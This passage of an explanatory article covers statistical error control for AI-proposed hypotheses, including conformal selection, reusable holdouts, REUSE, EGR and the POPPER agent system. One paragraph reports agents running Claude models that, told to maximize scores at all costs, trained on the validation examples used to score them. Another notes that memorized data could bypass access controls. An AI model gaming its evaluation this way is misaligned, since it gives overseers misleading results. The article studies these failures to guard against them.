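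Conformal p-values are weaker than ordinary ones in that they limit the probability that a candidate both fails and has a low p-value, not the probability that a failing candidate has a low p-value. If only 20% of candidates fail, a failing candidate could have up to a 25% chance of a p-value below 0.05. This is harmless as long as the new candidates fail as often as the old ones did.

### A test on HIV compounds

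Jin and Candès tried the method on 41,127 compounds already tested for activity against HIV, about 3% of which were active. They trained a small neural network on 60% of the compounds, used 20% for calibration and treated the other 20%, about 8,200 compounds, as new. The table gives averages over 100 random splits.

| Target FDR | Compounds selected | Actual FDR | Share of active compounds found |
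|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.5 | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 64 | 19.6% | 17% |
| 50% | 240 | 49.5% | 41% |

At the 10% level, about 24 of the 26 or so selected compounds were active, whereas a random choice of 26 would include about one. But the list left out more than 90% of the active compounds. The network had been trained only briefly, and a better one might find more.

They also tried a simpler approach based on conformal prediction, an older method that gives each compound a set of possible outcomes and guarantees that the set contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. When they selected every compound whose set contained only "active", about 80% of the selections were false. With 99% sets, more than 35% were still false. The guarantee holds on average over all compounds, but the errors were concentrated among the few that looked active.

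Random splitting makes the old and new compounds exchangeable. The experiment therefore confirms the theorem and measures power, but it can't show how the method would perform on compounds from a different source.

### The cost of a small calibration set

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), which a candidate receives if it outscores every known failure. With 99 calibration candidates, this minimum is 0.01. For 1,000 new candidates at level 0.1, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the *k*-th smallest p-value with 0.0001*k*. A p-value of 0.01 passes only if *k* is at least 100, so the procedure selects either at least 100 candidates or none.

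In general, the shortest possible list has *m*/(α(*n* + 1)) candidates, rounded up. With 999 calibration candidates, this minimum falls to 10. A laboratory that can test only 20 candidates needs at least 499 calibration candidates.

As with knockoffs, the minimum list size reduces power most when successes are rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 new candidates would succeed, at least half of any list of 100 or more must be false discoveries. To keep the FDR near 10%, the procedure can therefore select candidates in only about a fifth of runs, so on average it finds at most about a fifth of the successes, however good the model is. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) derives a general bound on power from this reasoning.

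Jin and Candès also give a randomized version in which p-values can fall below the minimum. It multiplies the added 1 in the formula by a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each candidate. This can produce a shorter list, but only by choosing at random among candidates that can't be distinguished using the calibration data.

### Selecting a language model's answers

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applied the method to text instead of molecules, selecting the outputs of a language model that meet a stated criterion. This requires a set of prompts with reference answers. Part of this set trains a small model to predict which outputs will meet the criterion, and the rest is the calibration set.

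Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions answered by two older language models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat. They counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. To predict correctness, they had each model answer every question 20 times and measured how well the answers agreed, along with other signs of confidence. At an FDR of 5%, the method selected half of LLaMA's correct answers. With 500 new questions and a model that is right about 75% of the time, that means roughly 190 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. For OPT, which was wrong about half the time, the method selected almost nothing at this level. A few hundred questions with reference answers were enough for good power.

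Asking models how likely their answers were to be correct, and keeping those rated above 95%, failed to control the FDR because the models were overconfident. It also found fewer correct answers than conformal selection. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) proves that, in the worst case, no signal inside a model can certify that a statement is true, though such a signal can certify that evidence supports it. Calibration avoids this limit by using outcomes from outside the model.

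Even with outside outcomes, a method can release only a few answers from a model that is often wrong. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) calculates that if a share μ of outputs is wrong and at most a share α of the released ones may be wrong, any method must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all outputs. If 950 of 1,000 hypotheses are false and the limit is 10%, the method must withhold at least 94% of them. Even a perfect ranking could release at most the 50 true hypotheses and five false ones. In tests with six language models, the best of three methods could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset and score at strict error limits.

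### Changing the plan during the search

Ordinary conformal selection requires the researcher to fix the model and the target level in advance. *ACS* (Gui, Jin and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the requirement to fix the model. Its procedure ranks the calibration and new candidates together, then removes them one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked. After each removal, it reveals the candidate's outcome if it came from the calibration set and recomputes the estimated share of failures among the remaining new candidates. It stops when the estimate reaches the target level.

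Until then, the researcher can use the revealed outcomes to retrain the model and reorder the remaining candidates, or to favor candidates unlike those already known. The laboratory can also test rejected candidates and add the results. The FDR guarantee still holds because the outcomes of the remaining calibration candidates stay hidden. An agent could run this procedure, as long as it has no other way to read those outcomes.

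Researchers can also choose the FDR level after seeing the data. Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, use e-values to produce a series of lists, each with an estimate of its false discovery proportion, and the researcher chooses among them. A laboratory that can test 20 candidates could take a list of 20 and see the estimated proportion of false discoveries in it. As in Fischer and Sechidis's version of knockoffs, the true proportion divided by the estimate averages at most 1, which is not quite FDR control. Suppose half of all runs have an estimate of 10% and no false discoveries, while the other half have an estimate of 50% and only false discoveries. The ratio averages exactly 1, but the FDR is 50% and the average estimate is only 30%.

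When candidates arrive one at a time, rerunning the procedure can reverse earlier selections, as with ordinary p-values. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each arrival a fixed share of the error budget. Selections are then permanent, but a rejected candidate can still be selected later.

*Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* returns a test's threshold to the budget once the laboratory confirms that the effect is real. In the earlier ten-test LORD++ example, confirming the seventh result before the eighth test would raise the eighth threshold from 0.059 to about 0.072. The conformal version of the method controls the marginal FDR.

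### When new candidates differ from old ones

All these versions need exchangeability, and new hypotheses are unlikely to be exchangeable with old ones. People chose the old ones because they seemed worth an experiment, and a program may be less selective. Jin and Candès acknowledge that laboratories may have picked the compounds in their records for particular features.

The base rate of failures may differ between the calibration set and the new candidates. Choi considers the case where failures are more common among the new candidates but have the same score distribution in both groups. If a share *p* of the calibration set and a share *r* of the new candidates are failures, the FDR at level α can reach *r* × min(1, α/*p*) in large samples. The next table applies this formula to the case where 95% of the new candidates would fail.

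| Failures in the calibration set | Highest possible FDR at level 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 20% | 48% |
| 10% | 95% |

A calibration set drawn from published papers could easily resemble the lower rows, because journals seldom publish failures. The remedy is to compare new candidates only with known failures, replacing *n* + 1 in the p-value with the number of failures plus 1. This controls the FDR whatever the base rates are, but it raises the smallest possible p-value. If 199 of 999 calibration candidates are failures, the shortest possible list of discoveries from 1,000 new candidates grows from 10 to 50.

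Conformal selection doesn't help if the new failures score higher than the known ones, and a generator that searches for high scores will produce such failures. Suppose a program generates 100,000 molecules, all inactive, and submits the 1,000 with the highest scores. Even if the 100,000 resemble the known failures, almost every submitted molecule outscores about 99% of those known failures and has a p-value near 0.01. The procedure at level 0.1 then selects all 1,000. Running it on all 100,000 would restore the guarantee, but a generator that changes each molecule step by step to raise its score doesn't produce such a list.

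A few such failures can make every discovery false. If 10 of 1,000 inactive molecules exploit an error in the model and outscore all of 999 known failures, each has a p-value of 0.001. The threshold for ten discoveries at level 0.1 is also 0.001, so all ten pass as false discoveries. More calibration data makes this worse. With 9,999 known failures, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, so one such molecule can pass on its own. Choi shows that the share of misleading candidates needed to push the FDR towards 100% shrinks in proportion as the number of known failures grows.

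Kotte calibrated thresholds for releasing language models' answers on one dataset and applied them to another, on which the models' error rate was above the target. The error rate among released answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases, and adjusting the threshold as feedback arrived did not help. A more cautious monitor, which checked every answer against the truth, certified none of the 16 cases.

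### Testing a random sample of the new candidates

The most dependable solution is to test a random sample of the new candidates and use it as the calibration set. Exchangeability then holds by design, however unusual the candidates are, as long as the generator doesn't change afterwards.

Conformal selection requires experiments on random candidates, most of which may fail. In an example from Choi, a laboratory tests 100 random candidates and 80 fail. To select from another 1,000 at level 0.1, it must choose either none or at least 100. Adding 199 failures from older records lowers this minimum to 29, but this is safe only if old and new failures score alike. Choi also derives a correction that makes pooling safe without that assumption, but the corrected method never selects a candidate that would not be selected using the random sample alone.

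### Reweighting past results

If testing a sample of the new candidates costs too much, researchers can reweight the old results to match the new mix of candidate types. Jin and Candès developed this approach in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023). Each calibration candidate's weight is the frequency of its type among the new candidates divided by its frequency among the old ones, so a known failure counts as three failures if its type is three times as common among the new candidates.

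The weighted formula adds the new candidate's weight to the count where the ordinary formula adds 1. With 99 calibration candidates of weight 1, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01 for a new candidate of weight 1 and 10/109, or about 0.09, for one of weight 10. A candidate is therefore harder to select the more it differs from everything in the records, and weighting cannot help if the records contain nothing like it.

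*Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) explains that the method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of candidates may change but any given candidate's chance of success stays the same. This is plausible for molecules in a fixed assay, because a molecule's structure determines its activity. For free-form hypotheses, nobody knows which features determine whether a claim is true. Nor does anyone know how to calculate the weights the method requires, which depend on how much more often an agent proposes a given claim than scientists used to.

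The weights are easier to obtain when researchers control the generator. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) reports an experiment on designing the protein shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy. The designs moved further from the training data as the design process more strongly favored high predicted scores. Weights based on the generator's probabilities gave well-calibrated predictions for individual designs despite this shift, but the experiment did not limit the FDR of a list.

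*ConfHit* (Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun, 2026) uses weighting to provide a weaker guarantee. The method returns the smallest batch of generated molecules that it can certify to contain at least one success, or reports failure if it can't certify even the largest batch. The probability of returning a batch with no successes is at most α. A batch of 20 molecules with 19 failures satisfies this guarantee, which may be enough for a laboratory that needs only one lead. The method usually has to estimate the weights, and its error control depends on how accurate they are.

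### Limiting how far the generator can move

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the shift instead of correcting for it afterwards. The method starts with a safe generator, whose rate of bad proposals is known to be acceptable, and an untested, optimized one. For each proposal, it divides the optimized generator's probability of making that proposal by the safe generator's. A cap on this ratio limits how far the final generator may depart from the safe one. If the cap is 5, the final generator will reject many of the proposals that the optimized generator makes 20 times as often as the safe one.

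Reweighting the safe generator's results by the same ratios gives an estimate of the error rate at each cap. Choosing the highest cap with an acceptable estimate would favor caps whose error rates were underestimated by chance. Prinster and colleagues therefore start with the safest cap, raise it gradually and go no further than the last cap before the cautious estimate exceeds the limit. In their experiments on designing biological sequences, a moderate limit on unusable designs even improved the results, because the search wasted fewer evaluations.

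The method needs exact probabilities from both generators, an unchanging environment, and losses with a known maximum. It limits the expected loss per proposal, not the FDR of a selected list. If an agent searches the web, runs code and rewrites its drafts, the probability that it generates a given hypothesis is hard to compute. The method also needs a safe generator to start from, and if 95% of new hypotheses are false, no existing generator has an acceptable failure rate. It is better suited to requirements that familiar designs already meet, such as that a chemist can make the molecule.

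### What counts as a success

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only the criterion used in the calibration set. For the HIV compounds, this was activity in a laboratory screen, which does not show that a compound would help a patient. In a second experiment by Gui and colleagues, a model wrote chest X-ray reports, and a report counted as acceptable if the program CheXbert found that it matched a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings. They point out that CheXbert's scores can differ from human judgments, so a doctor could still reject more than 5% of the reports on a list that meets its 5% target.

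The two kinds of error add up. If 10% of selected candidates fail the criterion, and 20% of those that pass it are also false, 28% of the list is false. The 20% figure may be much higher when another language model supplies the calibration outcomes, because models' judgments often match experts' only weakly.

Many discoveries must also meet several criteria at once, and making a separate list for each criterion and keeping the overlap does not preserve the guarantee. Suppose one list contains 100 molecules predicted to be effective, another contains 100 predicted to be safe, and 10% of each list is false. The lists could share just 20 molecules, the ten ineffective ones from the first and the ten unsafe ones from the second, and all 20 would then be false. In *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection*, Hao, Liao and colleagues (2025) simulated a simpler case, in which a value had to lie between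 two limits. When they selected for each limit separately and kept the overlap, the false share was 38%, above the target of 30%. When they scored each candidate on both limits together, it was 29%.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. When a laboratory uses one set for 50 screens, the screens' false discovery rates aren't independent. If that set contains unusually few high-scoring failures, most of the screens could exceed the target, and only new test results would reveal it.

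## When a hypothesis comes from the data that test it

Most of the guarantees so far require a frozen hypothesis, meaning that the researcher or agent settles its wording and test before seeing the data it will be tested on. But AI agents often explore a dataset, notice a pattern and test it on the same data. This is adaptive analysis, in which earlier results from the same data influence which hypothesis or test comes next.

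### Why the p-value loses its meaning

Suppose a dataset records the activity of 1,000 genes in 200 patients, and no gene affects survival. An agent plots every gene against survival, picks the one with the clearest trend and tests it on the same data. If the genes are independent, the smallest of the 1,000 p-values is below 0.0007 half the time and below 0.05 almost always. Testing at a p-value threshold limits the error rate when the gene is chosen without looking at the data, but not when the agent uses the same data to choose it.

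The agent reports one test, so correcting for the number of reported tests changes nothing. Correcting for all 1,000 genes would work here, but agents rarely choose from a fixed list. An agent that notices a trend among women over 60 will test that subgroup, but it would have tested smokers if the trend had appeared among them instead. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) explain in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that the traditional approach has to account for every test the analyst would have run if the data had turned out differently, which is often impractical.

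Even a complete record of the tests may not be enough. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no rule could predict the label with more than 50% accuracy. They split the records evenly between a training set and a holdout set, which analysts normally reserve for a final check. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and a size of at least one standard error in each, then combined 500 of them into a prediction rule.

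The rule's accuracy on the holdout was 63%, because it combined 500 attributes that each had a correlation of about 0.015. An accuracy of 63% on 10,000 records is 26 standard errors above chance, so it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 10,001 uses of the holdout. The correction fails because the analyst built the last hypothesis from the results of the other 10,000 tests.

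### Three routes from the data to the hypothesis

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave agents running Claude models direct access to the validation examples used to score them and told them to maximize their scores at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen examples. The agents often achieved this by training on the validation examples.

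**Earlier results steered the agent.** An agent that never opens the data file can still learn about its contents from the scores its submissions receive. This seems to do less harm in practice than the simulation above suggests. When Bertran and colleagues returned only a score for each submission, they saw no overfitting on any of eight datasets, even after several hundred attempts on some. They also cite a study of more than 100 data-science contests on Kaggle that found little substantial overfitting, although Dwork and colleagues had used Kaggle as an example of the problem in 2014.

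They attribute this to successful strategies being simple. A fresh agent given a description of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) came close to the original result in 38 of 41 cases. But these validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, and useful changes often had large effects. A search for weak effects in 200 patients has much less protection.

**The data, or papers about them, were in the model's training set.** Training data can shape a model's hypotheses as well as its plausibility scores. A model may propose a gene because it was trained on a paper that reported a chance result for that gene, with a p-value of 0.001. An agent that repeats the test on the same dataset will get 0.001 again, even if it had never opened the file before and no earlier result in the run influenced the hypothesis.

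Restricting access to the data file cannot stop an agent from using data it has memorized. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that memorized validation data would bypass their controls. Their agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best models. This suggests that the agents weren't relying on memory, but the researchers don't consider it conclusive.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst use one holdout set many times. The analyst can do anything with the training set but never sees the holdout. Each question must ask for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the accuracy of a prediction rule. The algorithm then works as follows:

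1. Compute the average on both the training set and the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, adjusted by a little random noise, return the training average.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout average with noise added, and deduct one from a budget *B*.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout when the two averages agree, and when they disagree, the noise hides the influence of any single record. Replacing one record therefore barely changes the probability of any answer, a property called differential privacy. Because the answers depend so little on any one record, the analyst can't tailor a hypothesis to the particular records in the holdout.

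The theorem covers *m* adaptively chosen questions. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true population value as long as fewer than *B* questions overfit the training set, provided that the number of holdout records is at least of the order of

(ln(*m*/β)/τ²) × min{*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ))}.

The required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so the holdout can answer a very large number of them if few overfit. But the constants in the proof are large. To answer 1,000 questions to within 0.1 with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, the holdout needs about 17 million records, while using a separate sample for each question would take only about 530,000 in total. For 100,000 questions, the reusable holdout needs fewer records, about 24 million compared with 76 million for separate samples.

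Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use. Their simulation used 10,000 holdout records and less noise than the proof requires, and Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting. When 20 of the 10,000 attributes had real effects, the analyst still found a good prediction rule. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) later proved tighter bounds. All these results limit the error of estimated averages, so controlling the FDR of a list takes a further step.

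### How many questions a dataset can answer

The theory uses statistical queries, which are requests for the share of a population that has some property. If the analyst fixes all the queries in advance, plain averages over *n* records can accurately answer nearly exponentially many queries in *n*. For adaptive queries, which the analyst chooses after seeing earlier answers, Dwork and colleagues showed in 2014 that adding noise to each average allows about *n*² accurate answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also gave a method for answering nearly exponentially many adaptive queries, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

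No computationally efficient algorithm with *n* records can accurately answer many more than *n*² adaptively chosen queries. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved a limit of *n*^(3+o(1)) queries, where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to O(*n*²), a constant multiple of *n*².

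Both theorems rest on these assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.
- The algorithm is efficient, meaning that its running time per query is polynomial in *n*, the number of attributes *d* and the size of the query.
- The data have enough attributes. It is sufficient that *d* grows as some power of *n*. If *d* grows more slowly, but still fast enough that 2^*d* is not polynomial in *n*, the proof needs exponentially hard one-way functions, a stronger assumption.
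- The analyst may choose any queries, and the algorithm must work for every population.

Steinke and Ullman's bound applies even to very inaccurate algorithms. When answers lie between −1 and 1, it rules out answering a share 1 − β of the queries to within 0.99 of the truth with probability one half, for any β below one half. Showing this takes O(*n*²/(½ − β)⁴) queries.

If the data have enough attributes, the limits hold even for algorithms with unlimited computing power, and without any cryptographic assumption. Hardt and Ullman's result requires *d* = *n*^(3+o(1)) attributes, and Steinke and Ullman's requires *d* = O(*n*²). Genetic studies can have this many, with millions of positions in the genome and only hundreds of patients.

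In the proofs, the analyst already knows the population and uses queries to find out which records are in the sample. The queries are based on fingerprinting codes, which were designed to trace pirated copies, and encryption hides from the algorithm how each query applies to records outside the sample. Once the analyst has identified the sample, it asks a question on which the sample is unrepresentative. The theorems show that no efficient method can guarantee valid answers to every possible agent beyond *n*² queries. They don't show that an agent looking for drug targets will overfit at that point, because such an agent isn't trying to identify the sample and exploit it.

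### Returning only the decision

A p-value can remain usable if the agent receives very little feedback from the data. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that if the earlier feedback could have taken *N* different forms, the probability of a false rejection is at most *N* times what it would be for a hypothesis fixed in advance. Ten yes-or-no answers can take 1,024 forms, so keeping the probability of a false rejection below 5% requires a p-value threshold of about 0.00005. *N* grows more slowly if "yes" is rare. For example, 50 answers with at most two yeses can take only 1,276 forms. The correction depends on the number of forms the feedback could have taken, so nobody has to list the hypotheses the agent might have proposed.

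Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust*, apply this idea to agents that repeatedly modify a program and test the changes on the same examples. Their method, REUSE, tells the agent only which change it accepted, if any. With *K* candidates per round, the error level for each comparison in round *t*, after *p* accepted changes, is

α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p*+1)],

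where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose the rounds in which the *p* changes occurred. The levels for all possible histories add up to at most α, so the probability of accepting even one false improvement is at most α. The levels fall quickly. With eight candidates per round and α = 0.05, the level is 0.0016 in round 1 and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ in round 100 after three accepted changes.

Sun and colleagues tested this on a program that classifies forest cover, with 30 runs of 200 rounds and 2,000 evaluation examples. Accepting the best-scoring change in each round produced about 390 apparent improvements, 75 of them false. REUSE accepted about 96 changes, none of them false, and its final programs were about as accurate. But a Bonferroni correction for 1,600 comparisons, which ignores adaptivity, also accepted no false improvements, so the experiment doesn't show that counting histories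 was necessary. The Bonferroni correction improved accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for REUSE, probably because the Bonferroni threshold was much stricter in the early rounds.

Bertran and colleagues found that agents performed as well with one bit of feedback per attempt, indicating only whether it was an improvement, as with full scores. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the guaranteed margin of error for accuracy grows from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

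### Evidence-Gated Research

Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, studies a search in which a new model replaces the current one whenever it appears to be better. Later proposals start from the new model, so a false improvement affects which hypotheses the search tests next. Guo's method, EGR, allows a replacement only after the following steps:

1. The search proposes a challenger, using any earlier results, and freezes it.
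2. The challenger must beat the current model by a set margin in every one of several environments. The researcher fixes the environments and margins in advance. The null hypothesis is that it falls short in at least one.
3. New paired comparisons of the two models produce an anytime-valid e-value for each environment.
4. The smallest of these becomes the challenger's e-value.
5. The challenger replaces the current model if its e-value reaches the e-LOND threshold, which depends on the numbers of earlier tests and replacements.

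Taking the smallest e-value is valid even if the environments are related. If the null is true, at least one environment's e-value has an expected value of at most 1, and the smallest e-value is never larger than that one, so its expected value is also at most 1. The FDR among replacements is then at most α, provided that each comparison is valid given everything that came before it and that decisions about which environment to sample next and when to stop depend only on past results. If anyone changes the challenger's prompt, settings or weights after seeing the evidence, it becomes a new challenger and needs new evidence and its own place in the stream.

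Guo tested the freezing rule with challengers that were all true nulls, using an e-value threshold of 20 and 100,000 trials per condition.

| Variants available | Frozen before the evidence | Chosen and tested with the same evidence | Chosen with the evidence, then tested on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063% | 0.063% | 0.054% |
| 4 | 0.060% | 0.223% | 0.042% |
| 16 | 0.062% | 0.988% | 0.059% |
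| 64 | 0.052% | 3.802% | 0.063% |

Choosing among 64 variants with the same data used to test the chosen one made false crossings of the threshold about 73 times as common, and testing on new data removed the effect. The increase is what one would expect from taking the best of 64 independent tests. The resulting false-crossing rate, 3.802%, is below the 5% that a threshold of 20 allows, but only because the test was very cautious to begin with. With 200 variants, the rate would be about 11%. A correction for 64 tests would also have worked in this simulation, because Guo knew the number of variants.

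Another simulation applied the same valid test to each new challenger without correcting for the number of challengers tested. When every challenger was a true null, the probability of at least one false replacement reached 0.999 by step 500. If the tests are independent, an error rate of about 1.4% per test is enough to produce that probability.

Guo also ran 5,000 complete searches of 20 steps. Some changes improved performance in the development environment but reduced it in a second, "audit" environment. Using e-LOND with development data alone gave an FDR of 62%, because it tested the wrong hypothesis. EGR made no false replacements, but its best version accepted only 25% of the real improvements it tested. A simpler rule based on average gains in both environments accepted 87%, with an FDR of 3.4%, and its final models did better in the audit environment. That rule has no guarantee,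 but in this setting EGR lost more by rejecting real improvements than it gained by avoiding false ones.

Counting correlated observations as separate evidence can also produce false discoveries. When Guo simulated highly correlated clusters of observations, 73% of true nulls crossed the threshold if each observation was treated as separate evidence, compared with 1.3% if each cluster was treated as one observation. Testing one environment at a time and stopping at the first failure cut the evidence EGR needed by 56% in a comparison of 600 pairs of models, with no loss of power. The experiments used small classifiers and synthetic data, not language-model agents.

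### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Main cost | The agent looked at the data | Earlier results steered it | Data or papers were in its training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the data | Lower power | Closed if the agent can't open the test part | Closed if each test part is used once | Open |
| Restricting feedback from a holdout | A large holdout or strict thresholds | Closed if the agent can't open the holdout | Closed within the proven limits | Open |
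| Collecting new data for a frozen hypothesis | New experiments | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Preregistering for the next language model | A wait, and no control over the new model | Partly closed | Partly closed | Open |

Splitting the data is easy but reduces power. If a test would have 80% power on the full dataset, it has about 51% on half of it and 14% on a tenth. Splitting also doesn't prevent overlap with the model's training data. If the dataset is public, the model may have already seen the held-out part in training.

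New data close all three routes because they did not exist when the agent settled on the hypothesis. If the agent then derives another hypothesis from the result, testing it requires another new dataset. Collecting one may take a laboratory months, so it makes sense to reserve new data for hypotheses that have already passed a quicker screen.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

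Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data, offers little protection when a language model produces the data. A researcher who uses a model to label texts can try many prompts in an afternoon, keep the one that gives the desired result, and then preregister it. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers develop the procedure on current models, preregister it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

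They tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, were AI-generated. In the other, models judged which of two days in a person's food diary had fewer calories, where the later day should be lower about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a result as false if a model labeled at least 3% of the reviews AI-generated or judged the later day lower at least 53% of the time.

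The false result disappeared with the next model in 17 of 23 cases (74%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026. Seven combinations had given a false result on the previous model, and six of them did not give one on the next. The protocol detected real effects about as often as rerunning the same model did. The median wait for an eligible model was about ten days.

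For the diaries, 27% of the false results carried over, so these figures do not amount to a 5% error rate. About 24% of all valid combinations of model and settings gave a false result on that task, so settings that had produced one with one model were hardly more likely than any others to do so with the next. The protocol seems to remove most of the advantage of searching for a favorable prompt, but not the errors that occur without a search. The 53% cutoff is also lenient. With 100 diary pairs, random guessing would reach it about 31% of the time, whereas a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 59%.

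The protocol does not change the texts. If an agent formed its hypothesis by reading them, a new model will label the same texts and may reproduce the same chance pattern. A later model is also more likely to have been trained on papers about a public dataset, including any that reported the result under test.

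## Agents that test one free-form hypothesis with accumulated evidence

Freezing a hypothesis and collecting new data help only if someone knows which measurement would settle it. For "The gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", the right measurement is unclear because no column in a dataset records whether one gene regulates another. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced POPPER, which seems to be the first agent system to test such hypotheses with a proven limit on the Type I error rate. Language models derive measurable statements from the hypothesis and test them one after another. The system multiplies the resulting e-values until the evidence is strong enough or it reaches its limit on the number of tests.

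### From a claim to a testable null

The main null hypothesis is that ZAP70 does not regulate the production of interleukin-2, a protein that makes immune cells multiply. To test this, POPPER needs a narrower sub-null about data, such as that the activity of ZAP70 across human tissues is unrelated to the activity of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. Rejecting the sub-null is evidence against the main null only if the main null implies the sub-null.

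Error control depends on how the test behaves when the hypothesis is false, but it is easy to check only how it behaves when the hypothesis is true. If ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, the two should rise and fall together, so the test has a good chance of detecting a real effect. But they could also rise and fall together without any regulation, because both are active in the same immune cells. The test would then reject the sub-null although the hypothesis is false. The same problem could arise in an example from Jin's (2025) talk *POPPER*, where the hypothesis was that the gene LRRC32 is a drug target for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. The sub-null was that the gene is not unusually active in the cell types involved. Inflammation could make a gene unusually active in those cells without making it a useful target.

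POPPER is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a scientific hypothesis but never prove it. However, like any significance test, POPPER tries to reject the null hypothesis, and failing to reject the null does not refute the hypothesis being tested. Its instructions for the final summary still require the verdict "False" whenever the evidence is too weak to reject the null. In the experiments described below, the evidence was too weak for about four in ten true hypotheses.

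### Design, relevance check and execution

The design agent receives the main hypothesis, the earlier tests with their p-values, and a description of each available table with its column names and an example row. It proposes a sub-hypothesis with a null and an alternative. It then checks whether the null of the main hypothesis implies the null of the sub-hypothesis, whether the proposed test repeats an earlier one, and whether the data can test the sub-hypothesis.

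A second model call, the relevance checker, scores the proposal from 0.1 to 1 and discards it if the score is too low. In a run on the gene GRAP2, a proposal to test whether GRAP2 and interleukin-2 activity correlate across tissues scored 0.8 and passed. A proposal to compare GRAP2 activity in tissues with high and low interleukin-2 activity scored 0.6 and was discarded, although both proposals test almost the same relationship.

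The execution agent then chooses a statistical test itself and writes and runs the Python code for it. For example, one proposal was to test whether the DNA around the gene MAK16 contains unusually many variants linked to immune traits. The agent counted such variants within 100,000 DNA letters of the gene, repeated the count for 500 randomly placed regions of the same length, and computed a p-value by comparing the counts.

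POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier e-values. It declares the hypothesis validated when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the error level. Huang and colleagues used an α of 0.1, so their threshold was 10.

### The three conditions

The theorem states that POPPER validates a false hypothesis with probability at most α under three conditions:

1. If the main null is true, every sub-null is true.
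2. Each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 if its sub-null is true, whatever the earlier data showed. The training of the models must also be independent of the data.
3. The decision to stop depends only on data already used.

Suppose the main null is true. Then all the sub-nulls are true, by the first condition. The second condition makes the running product an e-process, and the third ensures that it is still a valid e-value when POPPER stops. The product therefore reaches 10 with probability at most 10%.

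The third condition is easy to meet because the program stops according to a fixed rule, but whether the other two hold depends on the models. In the conference version of the paper, Huang and colleagues stress that an arbitrary language model does not naturally satisfy the conditions and that their safeguards enforce them only approximately.

To meet the second condition, the design agent chooses each test without access to the full tables. Jin adds that no round may reuse data from an earlier one. POPPER does not seem to enforce this. In the GRAP2 run, the correlation test had a p-value of 0.031 and an e-value of 2.8. The next test to pass the relevance check examined whether tissues without GRAP2 activity also lack interleukin-2 activity, using the same measurements of the same two genes. If the correlation had been a coincidence, the second test would probably have picked up the same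 coincidence. If it had also given the same p-value, the product of the two e-values would have been 8, close to the threshold, even though both reflected the same pattern in the data.

### The ZAP70 example

POPPER ran four rounds on the claim about ZAP70. The e-values in the table use the conversion *e* = 1/(2√*p*).

| Round | What POPPER looked for | p-value | E-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
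| 1 | Physical interactions between ZAP70 and proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
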